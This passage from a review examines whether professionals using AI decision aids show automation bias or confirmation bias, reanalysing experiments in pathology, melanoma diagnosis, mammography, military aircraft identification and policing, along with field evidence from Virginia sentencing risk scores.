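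Participants who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted it lost about a third as much confidence as participants gained when it agreed. This is better evidence of bias, but not conclusive. Those who kept their diagnosis were probably the ones who found the AI least convincing, so they had reason to lose less confidence, whereas the rise of 0.96 includes everyone the AI agreed with.

Becoming more confident is not in itself a mistake, even if the judgement doesn't change. In the worked example, the expert chooses A before and after the tool agrees, but her confidence should still rise from 70% to 84.5%. By the same arithmetic, in 9 cases out of 100 she will be wrong and the tool will agree with her. In those cases she will have reasoned correctly but become more confident in a wrong answer, which is false confirmation.

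Earlier experiments, which *What's the Difference?* also reviews, give clearer signs of error. Yaniv and colleagues (2009) found that people gained confidence from opinions that agreed only because they were redundant, and discounted independent opinions that conflicted, so their confidence did not match their accuracy. This is a simpler case of the radiologists' neglect of shared information. In a study by Kappes and colleagues (2020), participants bet on their own judgement and could change the bet after seeing a partner's. They took account of the partner's confidence when the partner agreed with them, but not when the partner disagreed. No belief about the partner's general reliability obviously justifies that difference, because a confident objection should count for more than a hesitant one.

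People also appear to think less after an AI agrees with them. In the self-diagnosis study, participants took an average of 2.7 seconds to give a final answer after the AI agreed and 6.0 seconds after it disagreed. Spending more time on disagreement is reasonable, but a professional who stops looking because the tool agrees is justified only if that agreement is as informative as the search she skipped. It is less informative if the tool makes the same mistakes she does or repeats her own opinion.

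### Which findings count as bias

By this standard, police officers' extra trust in advice that agreed with them is not in itself evidence of bias. The HOV was new to them, and although the instructions praised its record, they had never seen it tested. Nor is it evidence of bias in itself that mental health professionals preferred recommendations that matched their own diagnoses. Either group would be biased if the difference in their trust between agreeing and disagreeing advice was larger than their knowledge of the tool justified, but neither study measured how sure the participants were or how reliable they believed the tool to be.

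The American lawyers and police officers had less excuse for favouring their own forecasts, even over a survey of people like themselves. The average forecast of 286 similar people will usually be more accurate than any one person's, so a respondent needs a special reason to rank her own above it. But this is a general tendency to overrate one's own opinion, and the study did not link it to whether the advice agreed with the respondent.

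The radiologists' errors also count if we accept that they had enough information to know the tool was good. Of the two errors, failing to allow for shared evidence is more troubling because it is so easy to overlook. A professional can be modest about her own ability and consider the tool's advice fairly, yet still treat its agreement as an independent second opinion when it is partly based on the same evidence she used.

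The standard also applies to automation bias. An expert who gives up a correct judgement is not biased if they had better reason to trust the tool than their own reading. The radiologists who saw ten correct mammogram suggestions in a row arguably had such a reason.

However, the standard has a serious gap because it tests only whether people revise their beliefs properly, not whether the beliefs they start with are sound. An official who wrongly believes that Moroccan-Dutch teachers perform worse could follow every rule in this section and still trust a low score more when it concerns one of them, and that teacher would lose the job for no good reason.

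## Measuring both biases in the same experts

Most experiments described so far were better suited to detecting one bias than the other. To find out which bias causes more harm, researchers need a study in which the same people have a fair chance to show both.

### What a fair comparison needs

The study has to record each expert's own judgement before showing the advice. The mammogram experiment had no such record, so a wrong final answer could be either a reversal error or a false confirmation. The police study showed that predicting what experts in general would think is a poor substitute. Waiting a week or two before showing the advice should make experts less attached to their first answer, but their opinions can also change in that time.

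The cases need a known right answer. Otherwise researchers can count how often experts change their minds, but not how often they should have.

The tool must also give both congruent and incongruent wrong advice, so that false confirmations and reversal errors can both occur. Researchers who simulate the tool can choose its advice after the expert has answered, and so get enough of each kind. With a real tool, the mix depends on where the tool fails. To count missed corrections, the study also needs some correct advice.

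Finally, the experts need to reassess some cases without any advice. People who see the same case twice sometimes change their answer, either because they notice a mistake or because they abandon a correct judgement. Unless researchers know how often this happens without the tool, they will attribute every change to the tool. A comparison with human advice, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc used to define automation bias, cannot provide this baseline, because people may also copy a colleague.

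### One hundred wrong recommendations

Suppose experts answer 100 yes-or-no questions, getting 60 right and 40 wrong, and a tool then gives them the wrong recommendation on every question. After seeing the advice, they end up wrong on 12 of the 60 and 36 of the 40. They have accepted the wrong advice 20% of the time when it contradicted their first answer and 90% of the time when it agreed, which looks like strong confirmation bias.

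But an expert who ignored the tool completely would usually repeat her wrong answer and so appear to have "accepted" the advice. Suppose that a second look at equivalent cases without advice would have left 3 of the 60 and 34 of the 40 wrong.

| | First answer right (60 cases) | First answer wrong (40 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after the advice | 12 | 36 |
| Wrong after a second look without advice | 3 | 34 |
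| Errors added by the advice | 9 reversal errors | 2 false confirmations |

The advice added 11 errors, 9 of them reversals. Almost all of the 90% were mistakes the experts had already made and would have kept.

The baseline also shows how many chances each error had to occur. Without advice, 57 right answers would have stayed right, and the advice overturned 9 of them (16%). Only 6 wrong answers would have been corrected, and the advice prevented 2 of those corrections (33%). Agreement therefore caused errors at a higher rate but had far fewer chances to do so. The counts are more useful to a hospital estimating how many patients the tool harms, and the percentages to a psychologist studying how easily experts give in to each kind of advice. However, the 33% is unreliable because it is based on only 6 cases.

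Neither calculation includes the expert's confidence. Advice that agrees with a wrong diagnosis can do harm without changing the expert's answer, for example if it makes her surer of the diagnosis and she cancels a follow-up test.

A study of ear infections shows why the baseline matters. According to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosenbacke found that physicians almost never revised a wrong judgement when an AI agreed with it, and that these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. Like the 36 in the example, that figure includes errors the physicians would have made without the AI.

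### Twenty images, seen twice

Two papers from one German research group come close to a fair comparison. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports the number of reversal errors, and *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* covers false confirmation.

The two papers almost certainly analyze the same set of answers from one experiment, although neither says so. In both, 31 experts began and 28 finished, and the figures for how much time pressure increased reliance on the tool are identical. Neither paper can therefore independently confirm the other.

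The 28 experts were 25 pathologists, two pathologists in training and one other member of a pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years of experience. They had to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image of tissue were tumour cells. Pathologists do this routinely before genetic tests, because a sample with too little tumour DNA can produce a false negative. Counting the cells would take too long, so they judge by eye, and their estimates often differ widely.

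Each expert first estimated the percentage for 20 images on their own. Two weeks later, they estimated it again for the same images with an AI tool's estimate on the screen, for a total of 560 assisted estimates. The tool also marked the cells it had detected and showed a typical example of each type. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after three-quarters of that time, but the experts could still answer after the countdown ended.

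The researchers used a real AI model that they had trained on one collection of images, and they took the test images from three collections. As a result, the model was highly accurate on about half of the test images and made errors of various sizes on the rest. The experiment included recorded prior judgements, answers that at least one expert pathologist had checked, and wrong advice of both kinds, but it did not include a second round without the tool.

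The experts' average error was about 14.4 percentage points without the tool and 12.0 with it. Everyone worked without the tool first, so some of this improvement may have come from seeing the images again.

### Reversal errors in the pathology experiment

To count reversal errors, Rosbach and colleagues turned the percentages into yes-or-no answers about whether the sample had at least 25% tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. They treated an estimate as right if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure. They recorded a reversal error when the expert's first estimate was right, the tool's was wrong, and the expert's assisted estimate was also wrong.

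Such cases made up 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%). In 29 other cases, an expert moved from the wrong side to the right side after correct advice. By this standard, moving to the tool's side hurt slightly more often than it helped, even though the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average.

The 7% is hard to interpret because it is a share of all assisted estimates, including those in which the tool was right. A reversal error could occur only when the expert had been right and the tool was wrong, and the paper does not report how many such cases there were. Experts gave up a correct judgement in 38% of these cases if there were 100 of them, but in 19% if there were 200. Rosbach and colleagues point out that 7% falls within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review found in other medical fields, but any such rate depends partly on how often the tool makes mistakes.

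They also conclude that automation bias may not be the main bias in medical decisions with AI, because the experts moved to the tool's side of the threshold in "only" 67 cases (the 38 and the 29 together). But we can't tell whether 67 is a small number without knowing how many times the expert and the tool were on opposite sides. If there were 100 such cases, the experts moved to the tool's side in about two thirds of them, which would not show reluctance to follow it.

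Without an unaided second round, nobody can tell how many of the 38 reversals the tool caused, because experts' estimates can also change without it. For example, an expert might estimate 24% one day and 27% two weeks later, crossing the threshold without using the tool.

### Did agreement give the advice more weight?

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* uses a different standard. Its analysis treats an estimate as wrong if it is more than five points from the true figure. One part covers 216 cases in which the assisted estimate was wrong and the expert's first estimate, the tool's estimate and the assisted estimate were all too high or all too low. The further the tool's estimate was from the expert's first one, the further the assisted estimate ended up from the tool's. Each extra point of distance at the start left 0.61 points at the end. (The paper's formula, taken literally, would give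 a negative number here, so one of the distances presumably has its sign reversed.)

That result could occur without confirmation bias. An expert who always moves 39% of the way towards the tool's estimate, however far it is from her own, will always keep 61% of the original distance, which is what the analysis found. The authors recognise this, so they also estimated how much weight experts gave the tool when its estimate was within 15 points of their first estimate and when it was further away.

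| | Weight on own first estimate | Weight on the tool's estimate | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent advice (78 cases) | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
| Incongruent advice (139 cases) | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.24 |

The authors take the higher weight on congruent advice as confirmation of the bias. But the difference is very uncertain, because when two numbers are close together, it is hard to tell which of them a third number follows. Based on the published standard errors, the difference of 0.17 between the tool's two weights has a margin of error of about ±0.35.

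The selection of cases could also have created the gap. Suppose the true figure is 30%, the expert first says 50%, and the tool correctly says 30%. If she accepts the advice completely, her assisted estimate is right, and the analysis excludes the case. If she moves only to 42%, the case stays in. The analysis of the incongruent group therefore leaves out the experts who followed good advice most closely. In the congruent group, experts who copied the tool stayed in the analysis because the tool was always wrong by more than five points.

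The difference in confidence also has a simpler explanation. On an easy image, an expert is likely to be confident and to give an estimate close to the tool's. Showing that agreement made her more confident would require comparing her confidence in her estimate for the same image before and after the advice. Such an effect is plausible. *What's the Difference?* reports that experiments with numerical estimates have found that advice close to a person's own estimate increases confidence even when the estimate barely changes, and that the effect fades as the advice gets further away.

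Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, later estimated the weights across all 560 cases:

assisted estimate = constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × tool's estimate

They describe the pull towards the tool as anchoring, but it is not necessarily a bias. Moving about halfway towards advice is reasonable when the advice is independent and about as good as one's own estimate, a benchmark they cite. The weight of 0.44 probably also overstates the tool's influence. The tool's estimates contain information about the true figure, so they would help predict a competent expert's second estimate even if she had never seen them.

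The same problem affects one of the paper's more encouraging results. The tool's advice had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This may be because the experts were good at recognising bad advice. But in many of the cases where the tool did better, the expert's first estimate was probably worse than usual, so a second attempt without the tool would have brought her closer to the truth, and therefore to the tool's advice.

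### Time pressure

Before these papers, some studies found that people depended more on automation when they were short of time, while others found that they depended less. *What's the Difference?* reviews an experiment in which participants disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often when they had 25 seconds to decide than when they had 10.

In the pathology experiment, reversal errors occurred in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. With so few errors, the true rates could still differ by about four percentage points in either direction.

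Rosbach and colleagues argue that time pressure made the reversals more severe. In these cases, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. However, each average comes from 19 cases that varied widely, so the 8.4-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 12 points.

There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the tool in general. The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0 (no change from the first estimate) to 1 (complete agreement with the tool):

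reliance = |assisted − first| ÷ (|assisted − tool's| + |assisted − first|)

Average reliance rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference. The reliance formula ignores the direction of a change, so an expert who starts at 40%, sees advice of 50% and moves to 30% scores 0.33 despite moving away from the tool. But the regression weights also shifted toward the tool under time pressure. The tool's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of the expert's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

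It can be sensible to rely more on the tool when time is short. When the experts worked alone, their average error was 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it, so the countdown gave them somewhat less reason to trust their own estimates.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* also reports that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, perhaps because automation bias took over. Each extra point of initial distance between the expert and the tool left 0.65 points at the end without the countdown, but only 0.56 with it. An expert who treats all advice alike would produce the same figures by moving 35% of the way towards the tool without the countdown and 44% with it. The apparent drop in confirmation bias may therefore just be the general rise in reliance, measured in another way. The difference of 0.09 is also within its margin of error of about 0.13.

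### Why the two results cannot be compared

The pathology papers do not show which bias was larger, because one reports a share of decisions, the other reports regression weights, and they define a correct answer differently.

The definitions overlap. Suppose the true figure is 5% and an expert first estimates 15%. The tool's estimate is 28%, and she revises hers to 26%. This is a reversal error, which counts as automation bias, because she crossed the 25% threshold in the wrong direction. It is also a false confirmation by the other standard, because her first estimate was already ten points too high, the tool's was also too high, and the two were within 15 points of each other.

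The researchers have published their data, so someone could apply the 25% threshold to both errors. This would give the share of correct judgements that the experts reversed after wrong advice, and the share of wrong judgements that they kept when the tool's advice matched them. It would not show how many of these errors the tool caused.

### Both errors in diagnoses of melanoma

Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to*, made this kind of count for another group of professionals. In their team's study, 109 physicians diagnosed skin lesions as melanomas or harmless moles, then diagnosed the same lesions at least two weeks later with advice and explanations from an AI tool.

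| Share of diagnoses that ended up wrong | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first right | 58 of 853 (7%) | 64 of 146 (44%) |
| Physician first wrong | 160 of 359 (45%) | 131 of 150 (87%) |

When the AI was wrong, physicians gave up 44% of their correct diagnoses and kept 87% of their wrong ones. As in the invented example, the 87% includes errors they would have repeated without the AI. The physicians also gave up 58 correct diagnoses when the AI agreed with them. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations may be the cause, but people may also be inconsistent when they diagnose the same lesion twice.

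A rough calculation shows how much that inconsistency matters. In the 296 cases where the AI was wrong, the physicians were wrong in 150 at first and in 195 after the advice, an increase of 45. The calculation assumes that without advice they would have been just as accurate the second time, with any correct diagnoses they lost balanced by wrong ones they corrected.

| Changes in each direction without advice | Reversal errors added | False confirmations added |
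|---|---|---|
| 19 | 45 | 0 |
| 42 | 22 | 23 |
| 64 | 0 | 45 |

If the physicians were fairly consistent, all the added errors were reversals. If they would have changed about 28% of their diagnoses anyway, the two errors were equally common. They abandoned 7% of their correct diagnoses even when the AI agreed, which suggests a rate near the top of the table. But that figure may be too low, because the lesions that the AI got wrong were probably harder and because the AI's agreement may have made physicians less likely to change their minds. To settle this, the physicians would have to diagnose the same lesions a second time without the AI.

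### Measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that separate justified from unjustified changes of mind. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the definitions, which in words are:

relative AI reliance = wrong judgements corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong judgements that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right judgements kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right judgements that met wrong advice

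Low relative AI reliance means many missed corrections, and low relative self-reliance means many reversal errors. In the melanoma study, the physicians scored 55% (199 of 359) on relative AI reliance and 56% (82 of 146) on relative self-reliance. When the AI contradicted them, they switched to its answer 55% of the time if it was right and 44% of the time if it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad, but not very well.

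Lung cancer specialists and other doctors may have done no better in a more recent study. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, asked 20 physicians to predict whether immunotherapy would at least stop a patient's lung cancer from growing, first alone and then with an AI tool. The researchers checked the predictions against the patients' later medical records. The tool raised accuracy from 57% to 65% over 200 assessments. The physicians adopted 74.5% of its correct suggestions, but the specialists also followed 72.2% of the incorrect ones and the other doctors 63.6%. If these percentages include physicians who already agreed with the tool, they mix reversal errors with false confirmations. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, since even with 50 wrong suggestions per group, the margin of error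 would be about 18 points.

Researchers need to report the two measures separately because changing a tool can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people accepted more right advice with explanations that included examples than with explanations based on features of the case, but they also gave up more correct judgements than they did with no explanation. A combined score can hide such a trade-off. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points but did not measurably help participants tell right advice from wrong. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without an explanation and 37.7% with one.

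Neither of Schemmer's measures can detect false confirmation, because both leave out cases where the person and the tool agreed at first. Such cases made up two-thirds of the total in the melanoma study. A professional could have perfect scores on both measures and still stop looking for mistakes whenever the tool agreed with her.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance also depend on how each case turned out, not on whether the decision was reasonable. A police officer who always defers to a tool more accurate than he is has a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of zero. The zero looks like severe automation bias even if he had no way of telling which recommendations were wrong.

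## What makes one bias more likely than the other

The physicians in the melanoma study often gave up correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong, while most of the American lawyers and police officers moved less than halfway towards anyone's forecast. Both groups had professional training, so training alone cannot explain the difference. It may depend on how sure people are, how long they have done the job, what they know about AI, how well the tool has performed and what they stand to lose by disagreeing with it.

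Researchers can randomise some of these conditions, such as a tool's track record. For others, such as years of service, they can only compare existing groups, so some other feature of the groups may explain any difference in bias.

### How sure the professional already is

Even without bias, a firm opinion should be harder to overturn. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the user's, so that its advice carries odds of four to one. A doctor whose diagnosis it contradicts should switch if she is 60% sure (odds of three to two) but not if she is 90% sure (nine to one). The same doctors will therefore resist the tool in a study full of clear cases and defer to it in a study full of ambiguous ones.

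People seem to rely less on an AI's advice when they are more confident in their own judgement. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 206 trials in which an AI disagreed with one of 27 participants. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who were more confident in their own planning stayed further from the AI's suggestions. Both studies measured confidence but did not randomise it, and neither offers evidence specific to professionals.

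In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians who were more certain of their first diagnosis changed it less often (odds ratio 0.80). But certainty may make people less likely to change their minds whether or not they receive advice, since the physicians changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with suggestions and 47% without.

*Feasibility and impact of a computerised clinical decision support system*, an observational study of a tool for patients with chest pain, found that clinicians disagreed with the tool about which investigations to order in almost half of the observed cases and kept their original decision every time. In two thirds of the observed cases, they consulted the tool only after they had told the patient their decision and the patient had left. The study covered professionals at work but had no comparison group, and the clinicians may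 have kept their decisions as much because reopening them was awkward as because they were confident in them.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, varied how hard it was to form a judgement. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised the source, whether the recommendation was right, and whether they described the source as extensively tested or still being tested.

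Participants who received AI advice changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often with each added level of image difficulty. The hard images always came last, though, so tiredness or habit may have contributed. Participants who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got them all wrong. Practice scores reflect skill as well as confidence, and skilled people have less reason to change their answers. The participants were members of the public, not professionals.

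The police experiment does not fit the pattern. The officers were divided over the burglary, yet incongruent advice hardly affected their choices. It changed their choices most in the stabbing, where they had agreed most. However, the groups were small, and officers in an evenly split group may still each be quite sure of their view.

### Years on the job

Experience appears to reduce reversal errors but increase missed corrections. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment also resisted wrong suggestions best.

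In a hypothetical example of this trade-off, a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its mistakes are unrelated to its users' mistakes. When its answer differs from theirs, a novice follows the tool 70% of the time and a veteran 30%.

| In 100 cases | Novice | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the tool | 60 | 80 |
| Reversal errors | 8 | 5 |
| Missed corrections | 10 | 11 |
| Right with the tool | 74 | 80 |

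The veteran makes fewer reversal errors than the novice. But she misses slightly more corrections, even though she has only half as many mistakes to correct. The tool leaves her accuracy unchanged, while the novice, who looks more gullible, gains 14 right answers.

Experience does not protect everyone from these biases. *Do as AI say* found that physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to dismiss wrong advice, whether it supposedly came from an AI or a person. Those with less expertise in the task agreed with advice more. The lung cancer specialists followed wrong suggestions at least as often as the other doctors. Selten and colleagues cite earlier work that found confirmation bias among people who knew more about a subject as well as among laymen.

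The evidence on police officers is thin. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 retired Dutch officers with 180 online workers on a task of predicting where crime would occur. The researchers report that participants often showed confirmation bias. Explanations that combined text and graphics raised the officers' trust without improving their decisions. But the researchers divided the 12 officers among four formats, with about three in each.

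All these results come from comparing groups with different levels of experience, because researchers cannot randomly assign experience. Veterans are also older, trained at a different time and may hold different posts. Following the same professionals for several years would remove some of these differences, but their tools would also change.

### Knowing about AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, those who know a little to rely on it too much, and those who know a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with slight knowledge of a subject to overrate what they know.

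An index from 0 to 1 measured "AI background" by combining familiarity, practical experience and two quiz questions. In the study's statistical model, people with the least background had a 20% chance of changing an answer after AI advice. That chance rose to a peak of 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% for those with the most.

The falling part of the curve is weaker than these figures suggest. According to the published coefficients, the 16% is the prediction for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At 0.86, the highest score in the sample, the model predicts about 19%. The predicted curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, but three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so for most of them the model predicts more switching with more background. The raw averages, however, peak at a much lower score, near the mean of 0.22.

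Changing an answer does not always make it wrong. Participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. People this close to guessing lose little by following advice, because they have almost no judgement of their own for it to overturn. Among participants with low practice scores, the share of changes that corrected an error rather than introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. This suggests that knowledge of AI may help people decide when to follow its advice, but the researchers measured that knowledge and did not randomise it.

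In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets in a compulsory international relations course at West Point, the United States Military Academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
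| Average AI background score | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Changed answer after advice from a well-tested source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer after advice from a source still under test | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier images only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row gives the statistical model's predictions for rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice score. The task had only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to a wrong recommendation gave up a correct answer. These are therefore reversal errors, and cadets made fewer than half as many. The paper also gives raw figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong.

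The difference is large, but its cause is unclear. AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets were much better at the task. The model adjusted for practice scores, but five images are a crude measure of skill. The groups took the survey three years apart, and the public sample came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

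The cadets' resistance also fits poorly with Horowitz and Kahn's earlier model, which predicts the most switching at scores close to the cadets' average of 0.41. The newer paper weights the parts of the index differently, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the cadets should have been less resistant if the model's curve were a general rule.

Missed corrections are harder to judge from this experiment. The paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds and the public in 45.1%, but those figures probably include many people who had nothing to correct. Only about half of the recommendations were correct, so 45% of the easier rounds would be about 90% of those with correct advice. The cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft, so most of them had presumably given the right answer before the AI recommended it.

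Cadets are future officers with military training but little professional experience. The researchers randomly assigned descriptions of the source, and cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when it was described as well tested. The switching rates in the table are less certain than the ratio between them, because elsewhere the paper gives overall rates about twice as high. Young people in the public sample responded almost the same way to both descriptions.

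### What the tool has done before

A long run of correct advice gives people good reason to trust a tool and less reason to check it. By the reasoning used for the mammograms, a user who knew nothing about a tool and then saw 200 correct recommendations in a row could estimate a 99.5% chance that the next one is right. If she kept checking every recommendation, she would expect to find about one error in 200.

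Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A more accurate tool can still do less harm, because it gives users fewer errors to miss. Suppose one tool is wrong ten times in 100 and users miss 30% of its errors, while another is wrong once in 100 and users miss 80% of its errors. Per 100 uses, they would let through an average of three errors with the first tool and fewer than one with the second.

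A visible error should matter more when it comes early. If one of a tool's first three recommendations is wrong, the same user should put its accuracy at 60%, instead of the 80% that three correct ones would justify. One error in 200 recommendations should lower her estimate only from 99.5% to 99.0%. An experiment on algorithm aversion by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) suggests that people react more strongly than this. In another experiment, Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

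Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), who cite both experiments in *Bias in the Loop*, found no such effect when they randomised a tool's early record. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then checked the same seven figures, four of which were wrong, and the early record made no meaningful difference to how well they did.

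The participants were online workers in the United States, not professionals in the sense used here, as they had no particular training in emissions reporting and no responsibility for a real decision. Beck and colleagues also don't mention giving participants feedback on the first three figures. If they gave none, a participant who missed the early errors would have had no bad record to react to.

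Professionals may be in a similar position, since *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* notes that people who use such tools often get feedback on their decisions late or not at all. The mammogram experiment cannot isolate the effect of the tool's good record, because all the radiologists saw the same run of correct suggestions.

### Attitudes, and the cost of disagreeing

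Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their participants about AI a week before the task. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures.

The sceptics had an advantage because four out of seven of the AI's suggestions in this task were wrong. If scepticism makes someone equally more likely to reject right and wrong suggestions, it improves accuracy only when more than half of the suggestions are wrong. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, a sceptic would have to be much better at picking out the errors for her scepticism to improve her accuracy. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes but could not randomise them. In the aircraft experiment, attitudes to AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice.

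Half of the participants, chosen at random, only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the correct one. The extra work led people to reject fewer wrong figures and fewer right ones. It did not clearly reduce their accuracy, which was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it in a simple comparison, and the regression showed no difference. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants didn't improve accuracy.

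Some errors were also much harder to recognise. Participants caught 82% of misspelled numbers but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. This comparison uses only a few tables, which may have differed in other ways. Still, people who cannot tell that a figure is wrong will not correct it, even if they are willing to do the work.

Following the tool is sometimes the easier choice and sometimes the harder one. In the annotation task, agreeing with the AI took one click, while disagreeing could take more work. For the chest-pain clinicians, following the tool would often have taken more work, because it meant contacting a patient who had already gone home. Saving effort can therefore produce reversal errors in one workplace and missed corrections in another.

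### A police officer's first week and after two years

The following predictions are inferences. Most of the evidence behind them comes from short experiments, and much of it from people who are not police officers.

In his first week with the escape-route tool, an experienced officer will probably resist most of its advice on crimes he knows well. He has a firm view about cash-machine robberies and has never seen the tool tested, so he will probably send the car to the highway even when the tool is right about the town road. His main error is likely to be rejecting correct advice. He will probably defer more on an unfamiliar type of crime, and a new recruit is likely to defer more in general. If the tool made a visible mistake that week, both of them would trust it less for a long time.

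Which bias the officer shows over the next two years should depend mainly on whether he learns where suspects actually went. If he does, and the tool has usually been right, he may start looking at the screen before thinking about the roads. Reversal errors should then make up a larger share of his mistakes, although he may make fewer mistakes overall. His growing experience would work against this for the crimes he sees most often.

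If he rarely learns the outcome, he will have to judge the tool by how often it agrees with him. He can learn little from an empty road, because the suspects may have taken the other road or stopped on the way. After two years of use, he could still have the same confirmation bias, trust the tool more when it agrees with him, and have more examples of times he believes it was wrong.

A police force could test these predictions by randomly choosing which officers receive regular reports on where suspects went, then giving all officers a few simulated cases with wrong advice. If officers who had seen the tool's advice confirmed as accurate for two years rejected the wrong advice as often as they had in their first week, the tool's track record would matter much less than assumed here.

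## Evidence from courts, child protection and policing in practice

In most of the experiments described so far, participants' answers did not affect whether anyone went to jail or lost a child. Courts and government agencies have years of records from real decisions made with tools, and a few have let researchers randomise which cases came with advice. These records usually contain the tool's advice and the final decision, but hardly ever what the professional thought beforehand. A judge who overrides a tool may be sticking to a first impression, but she may also have information the tool lacks, or care about something other than risk. If she follows it, she may have skipped her own checks or reached the same conclusion independently. Field studies are therefore better at showing how much a tool changes decisions than which bias, if any, is responsible.

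### Risk scores in sentencing

In the early 2000s, courts in Virginia began using risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. A low score came with a recommendation of diversion, meaning a sentence other than jail or prison, but the judge made the final decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants whose scores were just above or below the cutoff. Those who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

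Defendants this close to the cutoff pose nearly the same risk, so the recommendation itself must have influenced the judges. That influence isn't enough to show automation bias, because a judge who has studied a borderline case and can't decide may reasonably follow an official guideline. Fewer than half of the defendants recommended for diversion received it, so the influence was also limited.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing sentences before and after the scores were introduced, using defendants who were not eligible for scoring as a control group. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but total incarceration for nonviolent offences did not change. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

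One reason is that judges were lenient with young defendants, who tend to have high scores because age is among the best predictors of crime. If judges had followed every recommendation, the gap in incarceration between young and older defendants would have grown by 15 percentage points, but it grew by only 4. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame, and a judge can hold that view while accepting that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend. The leniency therefore need not reflect confirmation bias, in which judges refuse to believe unwelcome predictions about the young. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the pattern of deviations as "suggestive of alternative objectives".

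The racial pattern looks more like selective adherence. Judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high scores. But Virginia's judges also sentenced Black defendants more harshly without the tool, so the difference may have nothing to do with how judges read the score. Statewide, the tool had no detectable effect on racial disparities, but they grew in the courts where it had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores.

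### Which overrides improve bail decisions

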